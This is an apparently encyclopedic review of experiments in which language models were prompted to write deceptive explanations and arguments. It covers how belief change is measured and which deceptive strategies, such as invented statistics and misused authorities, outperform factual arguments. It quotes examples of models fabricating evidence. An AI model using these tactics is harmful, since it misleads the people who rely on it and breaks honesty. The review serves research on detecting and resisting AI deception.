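# Deliberately deceptive AI explanations and whether people can resist them

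## What a deceptive AI explanation is and how its effect is measured

A deceptive AI explanation is a set of reasons a language model gives for believing a false claim, rejecting a true one, or accepting a wrong answer to a question. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluent arguments on almost any subject, and many will argue for a falsehood when someone instructs them to. Since the early 2020s, psychologists and computer scientists have shown such arguments to volunteers and measured how much the volunteers' beliefs change, usually in comparison with honest arguments. The results are relevant to misinformation and to AI development, since developers train and check models partly by asking people which answers are good, and people can rate a convincing wrong answer highly.

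### Explanations, verdicts and errors

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with an invented headline claiming that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. A doubtful reader asks an AI assistant, which replies that making vaccines involves lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography (separating the parts of a mixture), and that these processes give off carbon monoxide, which worsens climate change. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that either contributes much greenhouse gas. A reader who looks up "lyophilization" will find that it is a real process used to make vaccines, and may stop checking there.

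If the assistant had answered only "This is true", it would have given a verdict without reasons, which Danry and colleagues call a classification. An honest explanation gives reasons for the correct verdict, which here is that the headline is false.

"Honest" and "deceptive" describe an explanation's conclusion, and individual sentences in either kind can be true or false. For example, one trivia item listed in Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, an earlier version of the same study, is the false statement that the radius bone is in the leg. The honest explanation correctly rejects it, but then wrongly says that the bone in the lower end of the leg is the femur, which is the thigh bone.

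A model could also produce the freeze-drying paragraph by hallucinating, which means writing something plausible but wrong without anyone intending it. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deception from hallucination by the attempt to mislead. In most of these experiments, the researcher makes that attempt by writing a prompt that asks for the wrong side, so an explanation can be called deceptive without any theory of what the model wants. A reader who sees only the text cannot tell a deceptive explanation from a hallucinated one.

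Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. If the reader had said that vaccine factories were obviously heating the planet, a sycophantic assistant might have offered the freeze-drying argument because it fits that belief. A model instructed to argue one side does so whatever the reader believes.

One suspected source of sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training models. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers then train the model to produce more answers like those, often using a second model that predicts people's preferences. If the raters favour answers that flatter their views or merely sound right, the training makes such answers more common too.

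Some researchers use wider terms than deception. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts any attempt to change a belief or behaviour as persuasion. It defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, and deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. An experiment on "persuasion" may therefore include deceptive arguments, honest ones or both.

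### The standard experiment

Danry and colleagues used a procedure that most later studies broadly share. They started with statements they could establish as true or false, using news headlines in one arm and trivia in the other. The headlines included a false report that Elon Musk had offered to buy and delete Facebook and a true one about rats overrunning a Chipotle restaurant in New York, but not the vaccine headline. Labeling the statements needs care, because a wrong label turns the honest explanation into the deceptive one. Flight recorders are orange, but in the 2024 version Danry and colleagues label the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true in one illustration and false in the full list.

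The researchers then generated the explanations with GPT-3, a model several generations older than those of 2026. They gave it twelve sample explanations from a fact-checking dataset and had it complete both "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for each of 40 headlines, regardless of the facts. This produced five honest and five deceptive explanations per headline. They ranked the explanations by closeness to the headline and lack of repetition, then checked the facts and logic of the top ones by hand. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The researchers wanted the best deceptive explanations, so their results apply to selected texts, not the model's average output.

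The 589 participants in the headline arm each saw 20 statements. For each one a participant

1. rated it on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"),
2. read the AI's feedback, which was honest for some statements and deceptive for others,
3. could move the slider again.

About half the participants received only verdicts throughout, and the rest also received explanations. The second slider started at the participant's first rating, so anyone who continued without moving it was recorded as keeping the same rating. At the end, the researchers told everyone that some of the feedback had been "simply deceptive".

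The final debrief matters because a successful experiment of this kind leaves people believing false things. Some teams do much more than issue a notice. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Participants whom the model had misled then had a second AI conversation, which rebutted the false claims from the first. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video and a compulsory comprehension quiz.

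Many newer studies replace the single written argument with a live chat. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants rated their belief, saw either a warning or no warning, chatted for at least three exchanges with a model that tried to change their minds, and rated their belief again. A chat is closer to how people ordinarily use AI, but it is harder to control because every participant reads a different text.

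### Belief change

The most common measure is belief change, the second rating minus the first. A participant who rates the vaccine headline 2, reads about freeze-drying and then rates it 3.5 has a belief change of 1.5 points.

It matters whether researchers keep the sign. To compare deceptive with honest explanations, Danry and colleagues took the absolute size of the change. On that measure a second participant, who finds the freeze-drying story ridiculous and drops from 2.5 to 1, also scores 1.5 and looks just as persuaded as the first. (Their other main analyses used the rating itself, which keeps the direction.) Yeo and colleagues avoid the problem with an index that counts movement toward the argument as positive:

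PSI = S · D · (A_post − A_pre)

Here A is a person's agreement with a claim on a 7-point scale, measured before and after they read an argument about it. S is +1 if the person initially favoured the claim and −1 if they opposed it. D is +1 if the argument supports the person's initial view and −1 if it opposes that view. Someone who starts at 6, reads an argument against the claim and ends at 4 scores (+1)(−1)(4 − 6) = +2.

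Because the scale runs from 1 to 7, a person at 6 can move only one point further in favour but five points against, and a person at 7 cannot move further in favour at all. Yeo and colleagues also report a success rate that counts anyone who does not move as a failure for the persuader. So when opposing arguments appear to work better than supporting ones, some of the difference may arise because people had more room on the scale to move against than in favour.

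Ratings can also change without any argument. If researchers recruit people because they gave a high rating, some of those ratings will have been temporarily high and will fall the next time, which is called regression to the mean. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) measured this while testing whether AI could talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100 after a conversation with GPT-5.2 about the conspiracy, and by 1.4 points after a chat about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. A drop of 1.4 points hardly matters beside a large effect, but it could account for much of a small one. Dropout can also distort the result, because the people who leave halfway may be the ones the argument annoyed. More people left the conspiracy conversation than the unrelated chat, so the researchers reran the analysis with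 every dropout counted as unchanged, and they still found the effect.

An average also doesn't show how many people changed their beliefs by a large amount. In the experiment on promoting conspiracies, Costello and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards shifted people's beliefs by about the same amount on average, whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory. But 16% of those who heard the case against their theory shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

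Most second ratings come minutes after the first and have no consequences for the participant, so they are weak evidence of what someone will believe next month or how they will act. Akbulut and colleagues tried to get closer to actual behavior by following the final rating with two requests, one for a commitment in principle and one for a commitment of money.

### Compliance, accuracy and the choice of control group

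When a question has a fixed set of answers, researchers can count the answers people choose instead of collecting ratings. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two options per question. In a chat window, a human or model persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The compliance rate is the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader argued for.

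Read alone, compliance exaggerates. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, pushed wrong answers, quiz takers complied 45.7% of the time. But people who took the quiz with no persuader got only 70.2% right, which means they chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time unaided. Only the difference, some 15 percentage points, is the model's doing. Compliance also has a blind spot in the other direction. A quiz taker whom the model argues down from 95% to 55% confidence in the right answer still gives the right answer, and counts as fully resistant. (Liu and colleagues collected confidence ratings as well.)

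Comparing people's accuracy with a control group's accounts for how well people do without the model. The main risk is pooling questions where the model argued for the right answer with those where it argued for a wrong one. Accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for right answers and 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. These average 68.8%, so close to the unaided 70.2% that a researcher who pooled the questions might conclude that the model had no influence.

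"More persuasive" always means more persuasive than something, and the studies differ in what that something is.

| What the comparison group receives | What the difference then measures | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A bare verdict | The effect of adding reasons | Danry and colleagues |
| An argument that uses only facts | The effect of the deceptive techniques | Yeo and colleagues |
| One-sided information cards, no AI | The effect of talking to a model | Akbulut and colleagues |
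| An AI chat on an unrelated subject | The effect of the argument, with drift removed | Costello and colleagues, *Just the Facts* |
| No persuader | The whole effect of the persuader | Liu and colleagues |

The effect in the last row can be large even when the effect in the first row is small, because a bare "This is true" might have produced most of the large effect.

### Discernment and general distrust

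A person judging whether a claim is true can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Person accepts the claim | Person rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Claim is false** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

Deceptive explanations can cause both false acceptance and false rejection. The freeze-drying argument could lead people to believe a false claim, and an equally smooth argument that tabloids made up the Chipotle rats could lead them to reject a true one.

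Discernment is the ability to accept true claims and reject false ones. A simple score for it is the share of true claims a person accepts minus the share of false claims they accept. Someone who distrusts everything and is shown ten true headlines and ten false ones will reject all twenty. This person looks immune to deception if only the false headlines are counted, but their discernment is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as that of someone who believes everything (1 − 1 = 0). Someone who accepts eight of the true headlines and three of the false ones is fooled more often than the person who distrusts everything, but has a discernment of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

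An experiment that uses only false claims cannot distinguish people who can tell true from false from people who doubt everything. If a warning or a training course lowers belief in false headlines, researchers need to check its effect on belief in true ones before concluding that it helped. They need to do the same when measuring trust in the AI, because a participant who ignores all its feedback avoids the deceptive explanations but also gets no benefit from the honest ones.

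### Factual questions and opinion topics

All of this assumes that the claim has a known answer, as the vaccine headline does. The question of whether governments should tax vaccine factories for their emissions has no known answer, but reading the same false chemistry might still change someone's mind about it.

Yeo and colleagues study questions of this second kind, such as whether to limit space tourism or allow the sale of lab-grown meat. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write arguments on both sides using tactics such as invented statistics and misused authorities. On such topics, the deception is in how the argument supports its conclusion, rather than in the conclusion itself. Researchers can't compute accuracy, false acceptance or discernment, and can only measure whether people's opinions move toward or away from the argument. A shift in opinion is not always a mistake, since a person might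 reach a reasonable view for a bad reason. The researchers chose topics on which many people start out neutral, because settled opinions barely move. This makes differences between tactics easier to see, but the shifts may not be the same size on topics such as abortion or gun control.

Conspiracy theories mostly make factual claims. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting them, participants chose their own theories, and an automated fact-check rated 91% of these false and 2% true. The rest had no clear verdict, so for a few participants, the theory the model argued for may not have been false.

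## Whether deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones

Researchers who directly compared deceptive and honest explanations have variously reported that the two are equally persuasive, that deceptive ones are more persuasive, and that the answer depends on how the effect is calculated. Before their experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues noted that a model arguing for a falsehood can invent whatever evidence would help, while a model arguing for the truth usually has better real evidence, some of which its audience may already know. It is hard to guess in advance which of these advantages matters more.

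### Two experiments with GPT-3

The earliest of these comparisons is a small study, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022). Its 128 participants rated each of 14 true and false news headlines before and after reading an honest or deceptive explanation by GPT-3. The researchers told some participants that the explanations came from a human fact-checker and others that they came from an AI system, but this had no detectable effect on accuracy or trust.

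They converted the ratings into an accuracy score, which rises as a rating approaches the correct end of the scale.

| | Before any explanation | After an honest one | After a deceptive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

Averaged over the two kinds of headline, honest explanations raised accuracy by 23.7 points and deceptive ones lowered it by 24.2. That fits the paper's conclusion that people are just as likely to believe either kind of explanation. But the paper's statistical tests compare accuracy before and after each kind of explanation, so they show only that both kinds affect accuracy. Danry and colleagues report no test of whether the two effects are the same size, and 128 people is a small sample for ruling out a difference.

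The averages don't show that, in this experiment, accuracy depended more on whether an explanation supported or attacked the headline than on whether it was honest or deceptive. Explanations in favour of a headline moved accuracy by 31 points when the headline was true and 37 when it was false. Explanations against a headline moved it by 17 points when the headline was false and 11 when it was true.

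The larger study that Danry and colleagues published in 2025 used the same model and much the same method with 28 headlines, and here deception came out ahead. On false headlines, participants changed their ratings by an average of 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one, on the scale from 1 to 5. On true headlines the changes were 0.54 and 0.94. The paper reports the differences, 0.29 and 0.40, as regression coefficients (betas), and both are too large to put down to chance. (In the appendix these figures stand under the headings "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items". That looks like a slip, because the paper's text assigns them to false and true headlines, and the numbers of ratings in the two columns add up to exactly the number of headline ratings in the explanation group.)

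One reason for caution is that Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, meaning they had not published a plan to make it before collecting the data. Researchers who choose a comparison afterwards can unintentionally pick one that gives a striking result, and the choice of measure matters a lot here, as the arithmetic further down shows. Whether an explanation was honest or deceptive also accounts for only 2% to 4% of the variation between individual responses in how far ratings moved. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotion may explain why deception did better, as they seem to explain why false news spreads faster than true news, but they did not test this.

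The 2024 version of the study by Danry and colleagues reports 1,192 participants and the 2025 paper reports 589, which can make one experiment look like two. The larger number includes about 600 people who rated trivia statements instead of headlines. The results for headlines, including the coefficients, are the same in both versions. One sentence in the 2025 paper still reports 23,840 ratings from 589 participants, although 589 people rating 20 headlines each gives 11,780. Of those 589 people, 289 saw only verdicts without explanations, so the comparison of honest with deceptive explanations uses only the other 300.

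### What the reasons add to a bare verdict

The 289 people who saw only verdicts show how much the reasons added. The regression in the 2025 paper gives these average ratings after the AI's feedback:

| Headline and feedback | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, honest feedback | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, deceptive feedback | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, honest feedback | 3.62 | 3.77 |
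| True headline, deceptive feedback | 2.61 | 2.36 |

A wrong verdict from the AI, with no reasons given, had about 70% of the effect of a deceptive explanation. On false headlines, people who saw a wrong verdict gave ratings 0.71 points higher than people who saw a correct one, and adding reasons widened this gap to 1.03 points. On true headlines, reasons widened the gap from 1.01 to 1.41 points.

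Danry and colleagues found that adding reasons to a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.40. The second figure is the sum of the 0.32 and the regression term of −0.72 reported for true headlines. For trivia statements, reasons made no clear difference to the effect of a wrong verdict.

The added effect of the explanations was still enough to reverse the order of the ratings. After deceptive verdicts alone, people rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones, at 2.61 against 2.39. After deceptive explanations, they rated false headlines higher, at 2.64 against 2.36 for true ones.

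### Claude, DeepSeek and paid human persuaders

Liu and colleagues tested live chat instead of written explanations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-3. Of their 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had to argue for. Some questions were ordinary trivia and some asked for forecasts, such as whether a share index would rise. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, for example whether the longest river in South America is the Amazon or the "Oiticica".

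For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Claude was told in its prompt that this was a role-playing game, that its partner had consented to it, and that lying was fine. In one chat where it had to deny that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, Claude wrote that the ship was HMS *Endeavour* and claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

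Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. With human persuaders, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%. Most of the gap between right and wrong answers comes from what the quiz takers already knew, so the comparison with people working alone is more informative.

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracies. The follow-up had its own group of people who took the quiz alone.

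| Persuader | Accuracy alone | After arguments for the right answer | After arguments for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Both models did more harm, in percentage points, when they argued for wrong answers than good when they argued for right ones, while the human persuaders did as much harm as good. Both models were also better than the humans at misleading people. Claude was better at informing them too, but DeepSeek had no clear lead over the humans there. The DeepSeek comparison is weaker because the human persuaders took part in the earlier experiment, and Liu and colleagues could compare them with DeepSeek only on the question types that both experiments shared.

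People complied with truthful persuasion 88.6% of the time but were right only 82.4% of the time, probably because the quiz included forecasts. Nobody knew their outcomes during the quiz, so a "truthful" persuader argued for whatever the recent trend suggested, and trends don't always continue. Without the forecasts, Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy by about 14 points and its deceptive ones lowered it by about 19, so deception's lead in points is larger than when forecasts are included.

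### How much room each side has to move

All these comparisons measure how many points a rating moves, and honest and deceptive explanations rarely have the same room to move it. If everyone rates a false headline at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, an honest explanation can lower the rating by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one can raise it by up to 3. Suppose the honest explanation convinces everyone completely and the rating drops to 1, while the deceptive one leaves people wavering at 3.5. The deceptive explanation then counts as more persuasive because it moved the rating by 1.5 points instead of 1, even though the honest one could not have done better.

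The figures from Danry and colleagues allow a rough check of how far this affects their result. Honest explanations left false headlines at 1.61 after an average change of 0.39, which puts the starting point at about 2.0. Deceptive explanations left them at 2.64 after a change of 0.68, which also gives about 2.0. The same sum for true headlines gives starting points of 3.2 and 3.3. (This assumes that almost everyone who moved went in the AI's direction. If many had gone the other way, the estimates from honest and deceptive explanations would not agree so well.)

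On false headlines, honest explanations could lower belief by only about 1 point, and they achieved 39% of that. Deceptive explanations could raise it by about 3 points, and they achieved less than a quarter of that. Deception moved people further on false headlines, but this could be entirely because a larger change was possible. The possible changes were more even for true headlines, where belief could rise by about 1.7 points or fall by about 2.3. Honest explanations achieved about a third of the possible rise, and deceptive ones achieved roughly two-fifths of the possible fall. So there is some evidence that GPT-3 was better at reducing belief in true headlines than at increasing it, but the evidence that it was better at promoting false headlines than at debunking them is weak.

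Liu and colleagues' quiz has the same problem, because people working alone got 70.2% right. Deception lowered accuracy by 15.1 of a possible 70.2 points, or about 22%, while truthful persuasion raised it by 12.2 of a possible 29.8 points, or about 41%. For DeepSeek the shares are 23% for deception and 34% for truth, and for the human persuaders they are 11% and 26%. Truthful persuasion achieved a larger share of its possible effect in all three comparisons.

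Liu and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, and one of their preregistered checks shows how much it matters. They dropped the 12 easiest questions, which more than 90% of people had answered correctly on their own. Accuracy on those questions could fall much further than it could rise. With all the questions included, Claude's deceptive arguments had changed accuracy more than its truthful ones. Without those 12, the truthful arguments had the larger effect, raising accuracy by 15.3 points while the deceptive ones lowered it by 10.9.

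Honest persuasion achieved a larger share of its available room partly because it had the easier audience. People who would have answered wrongly were often guessing, and guessers are easy to move, whereas many of those who would have answered correctly knew the answer. The larger share therefore doesn't establish that the truth is more persuasive, or that the share of available room is the correct measure.

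Measured in odds, truthful and deceptive arguments had about equal effects. People working alone were right about 2.4 times for each time they were wrong. Claude's truthful arguments raised this to 4.7 and its deceptive ones lowered it to 1.2, so truth doubled the odds of a right answer and deception nearly halved them. In the same data, deception had the larger effect in percentage points, while truth had the larger effect as a share of the largest change possible in each direction. Percentage points are useful for estimating how many wrong answers a deceptive chatbot would cause, but they are a poor guide to which side argues better.

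### People who start near the middle

Testing people who could go either way allows a cleaner comparison of the two sides. Costello and colleagues accepted only participants who rated the truth of their chosen conspiracy theory strictly between 25 and 75 out of 100. The average rating was about 55, so it could rise by about 45 points or fall by about 55. Participants then sent the model four or five messages on average.

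The table below shows how beliefs changed across four experiments with 3,996 people in total. It excludes GPT-5.2 because that model mostly refused to argue for the theories.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o instructed to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
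| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the experiment with the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, which had 1,092 participants, debunking and promotion were about equally persuasive. Promotion's 1.5-point lead could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 1-point lead for debunking to a 4-point lead for promotion, but not with a large advantage for either. Standard GPT-4o gave much the same result with 814 participants.

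In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested newer models, which shifted people's beliefs further in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 were somewhat more persuasive when promoting theories, while Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive when debunking them. GPT-5.2 really tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. This is a good sign for the model's safeguards, but it is weak evidence of how persuasive a deceptive argument from GPT-5.2 would be.

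Among the GPT-4o experiments, truth had a clear advantage only when the model was instructed to argue accurately. Promoting the theory lost about two-thirds of its effect, while debunking stayed about as strong. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory and argued against it, but promotion was weaker even when the model continued to promote it. Promotion still had some effect, since accurate statements can mislead when the model picks suggestive ones and leaves out their context.

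Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the ties. The deceptive side nearly always argued that a claim was true, while the honest side argued that it was false. If people are easier to talk into a claim than out of one, as the small GPT-3 experiment from 2022 hinted, this could have helped the deceptive side and hidden an advantage for honesty. Except in the experiment that required accuracy, the prompts also let the model invent evidence on both sides, so the support for the debunking may have been made up even though its conclusion was honest.

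Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided easy questions and one-sided conclusions. They wrote 30 two-choice puzzles about physics, probability, logic and facts, and picked ones that people found hard. In a trial, 90 students averaged 47% accuracy, about the same as guessing. New participants answered the puzzles, discussed five with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, and then answered those five again.

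On these questions, Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that arguing for the truth makes an AI more persuasive. An advantage appeared only when participants had been very confident in their original answer, and it did not appear when the AI gave a static hint naming an answer instead of holding a conversation. In their first experiment, an adviser that had been right four times in a row moved people's confidence by about 45 points on the fifth question, and by 46 points when it argued for a falsehood on that question. The second figure comes from only 24 people, so the similarity is weak evidence, but there is no sign that arguing for a falsehood made the adviser much less persuasive.

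The role of confidence suggests a way to reconcile these results with the quiz. The truth may have much less of an advantage when listeners know little about the subject. Someone who knows that the Amazon is in South America can use that knowledge to reject a bad argument, but someone guessing at a physics puzzle has nothing to check the argument against. None of these experiments tests this directly, which would require varying what people know while keeping the arguments the same.

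### Ratings of the argument and willingness to repeat it

Besides measuring belief, Costello and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the AI. In the experiment with the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, participants rated the deceptive side's arguments as stronger than the debunking side's, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84. They also found the deceptive side more collaborative and said it gave them more information that was new to them. They rated the two sides as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after deceptive conversations and 0.37 after debunking ones.

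Some of this may have little to do with deception. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so a model that promoted the theory was agreeing with a suspicion they already had, while one that debunked it was contradicting them. People are also less likely to have heard the arguments for a conspiracy theory than the official account. Standard GPT-4o produced a similar pattern, although the difference in trust was no longer statistically clear. The paper is inconsistent about which side received better ratings overall. The abstract and the figures for the two experiments just described favor the promoting side, but a sentence that pools all four experiments favors the debunking side, so the ratings are less certain than the changes in belief.

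Honest explanations did much better than deceptive ones when the researchers asked what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the chat and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion by Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 raised supportive posting by less than 9 points, and promotion by Gemini 3 Pro raised it by about 4. None of these increases was statistically clear. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Participants didn't publish their posts, so the experiment measured only what they intended to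 do.

### What "more convincing" can mean

In the 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues, deceptive explanations shifted people's beliefs more than honest ones did, but people still ended up agreeing more with the honest explanations because they had been leaning towards the right answer before they read anything. After honest explanations, people rated true headlines 3.77 and false ones 1.61 on average, fairly close to the end of the scale that each explanation argued for. After deceptive explanations, they rated false headlines 2.64, still below the midpoint. In the conspiracy experiments, participants started out leaning slightly towards the theory, and the deceptive side ended up with more agreement.

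Deceptive explanations can produce a larger average change than honest ones without persuading most people. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people rejected Claude's wrong answer more often than they accepted it, and even without the 12 easiest questions they accepted it only about half the time.

Danry and colleagues tested only selected explanations, so we can't generalize their results to everything a model might write. The honest and deceptive texts they kept did not differ detectably in length, reading level or tone. This makes the comparison between the selected texts fair, but unselected deceptive explanations from GPT-3 might have done better or worse against unselected honest ones.

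In all of these experiments, participants were given only one side of each claim before giving the rating or answer that the researchers compared. A deceptive explanation that moves people by 0.94 points on its own could move them much less beside an honest explanation of the same headline, and none of these comparisons shows which explanation people would believe if they read both.

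## False, selective and vague evidence in deceptive arguments

Deceptive arguments usually mix false statements with true ones. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, an earlier version of their conspiracy study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran an automated fact-check on everything GPT-4o told participants. When the version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards promoted conspiracy theories, about 20% of its factual claims scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 10% when it debunked them. In one conversation, it cited "classified documents" and independent laboratory tests as evidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and the participant's belief rose from 49 to 99 out of 100. Inventing evidence is the most obvious way to mislead, but a model can also leave out important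 facts or make claims too vague to check.

### Eight strategies and how they distort information

Yeo and colleagues drew up a list of deceptive strategies from 3,360 arguments by language models, 840 from each of four model families. The Claude arguments came from an earlier study by Anthropic, Claude's developer, in which five Claude models argued for 56 claims about social issues and were free to deceive. Yeo and colleagues gave the same task to five models from each of the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families.

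Two people and three AI models then labelled the main deceptive pattern in each argument and quoted the words that showed it. No AI model labelled arguments from its own family, since it might have repeated its own habits in the analysis. Experts merged the labels into 79 candidate strategies. They kept a candidate only if it appealed to logic, emotion or the credibility of a source, and if it also distorted information in at least one of these ways:

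- falsification, which means stating something untrue
- concealment, which means holding back something the reader needs to know
- equivocation, which means blurring the point, for example with loaded wording or a change of subject

After the experts had combined the overlapping candidates, eight strategies remained.

| Strategy | Main distortion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Falsification | A supposed World Health Organization report finds that 15% of imported medicines are counterfeit or substandard |
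| Logical fallacies | Equivocation | Journalists are legally responsible for their articles, so social media platforms should be responsible for users' posts |
| Topic manipulation | Equivocation | Opponents of anti-ageing therapy are mostly establishment doctors protecting their own interests |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Concealment | The side effects of banning petrol cars are speculation, and there is no time to wait for perfect electric ones |
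| Emotional manipulation | Equivocation | Our children will inherit 50-degree heatwaves, and geoengineering is the last hope |
| Appeal to social norms | Concealment | Most developed countries already register drones, so we can't fall behind |
| Manipulative framing | Equivocation | Anti-ageing treatment is a beacon of hope for all humanity |
| Authority misuse | Falsification | A Nobel laureate and 500 psychologists endorse AI companions |

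These strategies overlap. Information manipulation includes both inventing data and selecting from real data, although selecting is a kind of concealment. In an example of selection from Yeo and colleagues, a model defended lab-grown meat by citing a study's figure of an 82–87% cut in greenhouse gas emissions, but left out that such cuts are not yet technically possible. Other strategies need not involve any false statement. For example, most developed countries may well register drones, and that could be a fair point in a debate about whether to do so.

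Yeo and colleagues report high agreement between the experts, but they counted two labels as matching if the experts decided after discussion that the labels meant the same thing. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether outside readers could tell the strategies apart.

### Which strategies beat a factual argument

For the experiment, Yeo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, write new arguments of 250 to 300 words on both sides of ten topics. They divided 602 participants into ten groups of about 60. Eight groups read arguments that were each meant to use a single strategy. A control group read arguments that relied only on facts, such as verifiable statistics and real research findings. The last group read arguments that combined emotional manipulation, information manipulation and manipulative framing. Every participant read ten arguments, five that supported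 their initial view and five that opposed it.

Four strategies succeeded clearly more often when the argument opposed the reader's view:

| Strategy | Success when supporting the reader's view | Success when opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | 35.2% | 69.7% |
| Uncertainty exploitation | 28.2% | 57.3% |
| Authority misuse | 27.0% | 39.7% |
| Topic manipulation | 27.3% | 39.0% |

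Any movement toward the argument counts as a success, so 69.7% is not the share of people who changed sides. People have more room to move against a view they hold than further toward it, which probably explains part of the difference between the two columns.

The control group is a better comparison, because its readers' views could shift just as far. Yeo and colleagues compared the groups using their persuasion index (PSI), which measures how far readers moved toward the argument. Only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation clearly beat the factual arguments, and only when the text opposed the reader's view. The other six strategies, including fake endorsements and emotional appeals, showed no clear advantage over facts. Groups of 60 are too small to rule out a modest advantage, and each strategy had only 20 texts, so an unusually good or bad batch could have affected its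 result.

The index also requires a starting side for each reader, but many people are neutral on these topics. The researchers assigned neutral readers a side afterwards, based on the argument they had read. Some people counted as moving against their initial view therefore had no initial view.

Both successful strategies appeal to logic, and Yeo and colleagues suggest that such strategies work best in brief encounters, while appeals to emotion and credibility may need longer conversations. But logical fallacies and topic manipulation also appeal to logic, and they didn't beat the control. The content of the successful strategies may matter more than the kind of appeal. Information manipulation gives the reader specific evidence, and uncertainty exploitation raises a risk that nobody can disprove.

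Other evidence suggests that specific facts account for much of the persuasive effect, at least in honest arguments. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues varied the instructions for a model that was debunking conspiracy theories. A model that could present facts and counterarguments but was not told to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points out of 100, about as much as the ordinary version. The effect was much smaller when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. They did not test invented facts, but readers who cannot tell them from real ones have no reason to find them less convincing.

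Arguments that combined several strategies, including information manipulation, were no more persuasive than arguments that used the best single strategy. Yeo and colleagues suggest that one strong strategy may already persuade readers as much as an argument can, or that several together may make readers suspicious. It could also be that emotional appeals and loaded wording left less room for invented statistics in arguments of the same length.

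### Doubting the statistic and accepting the story

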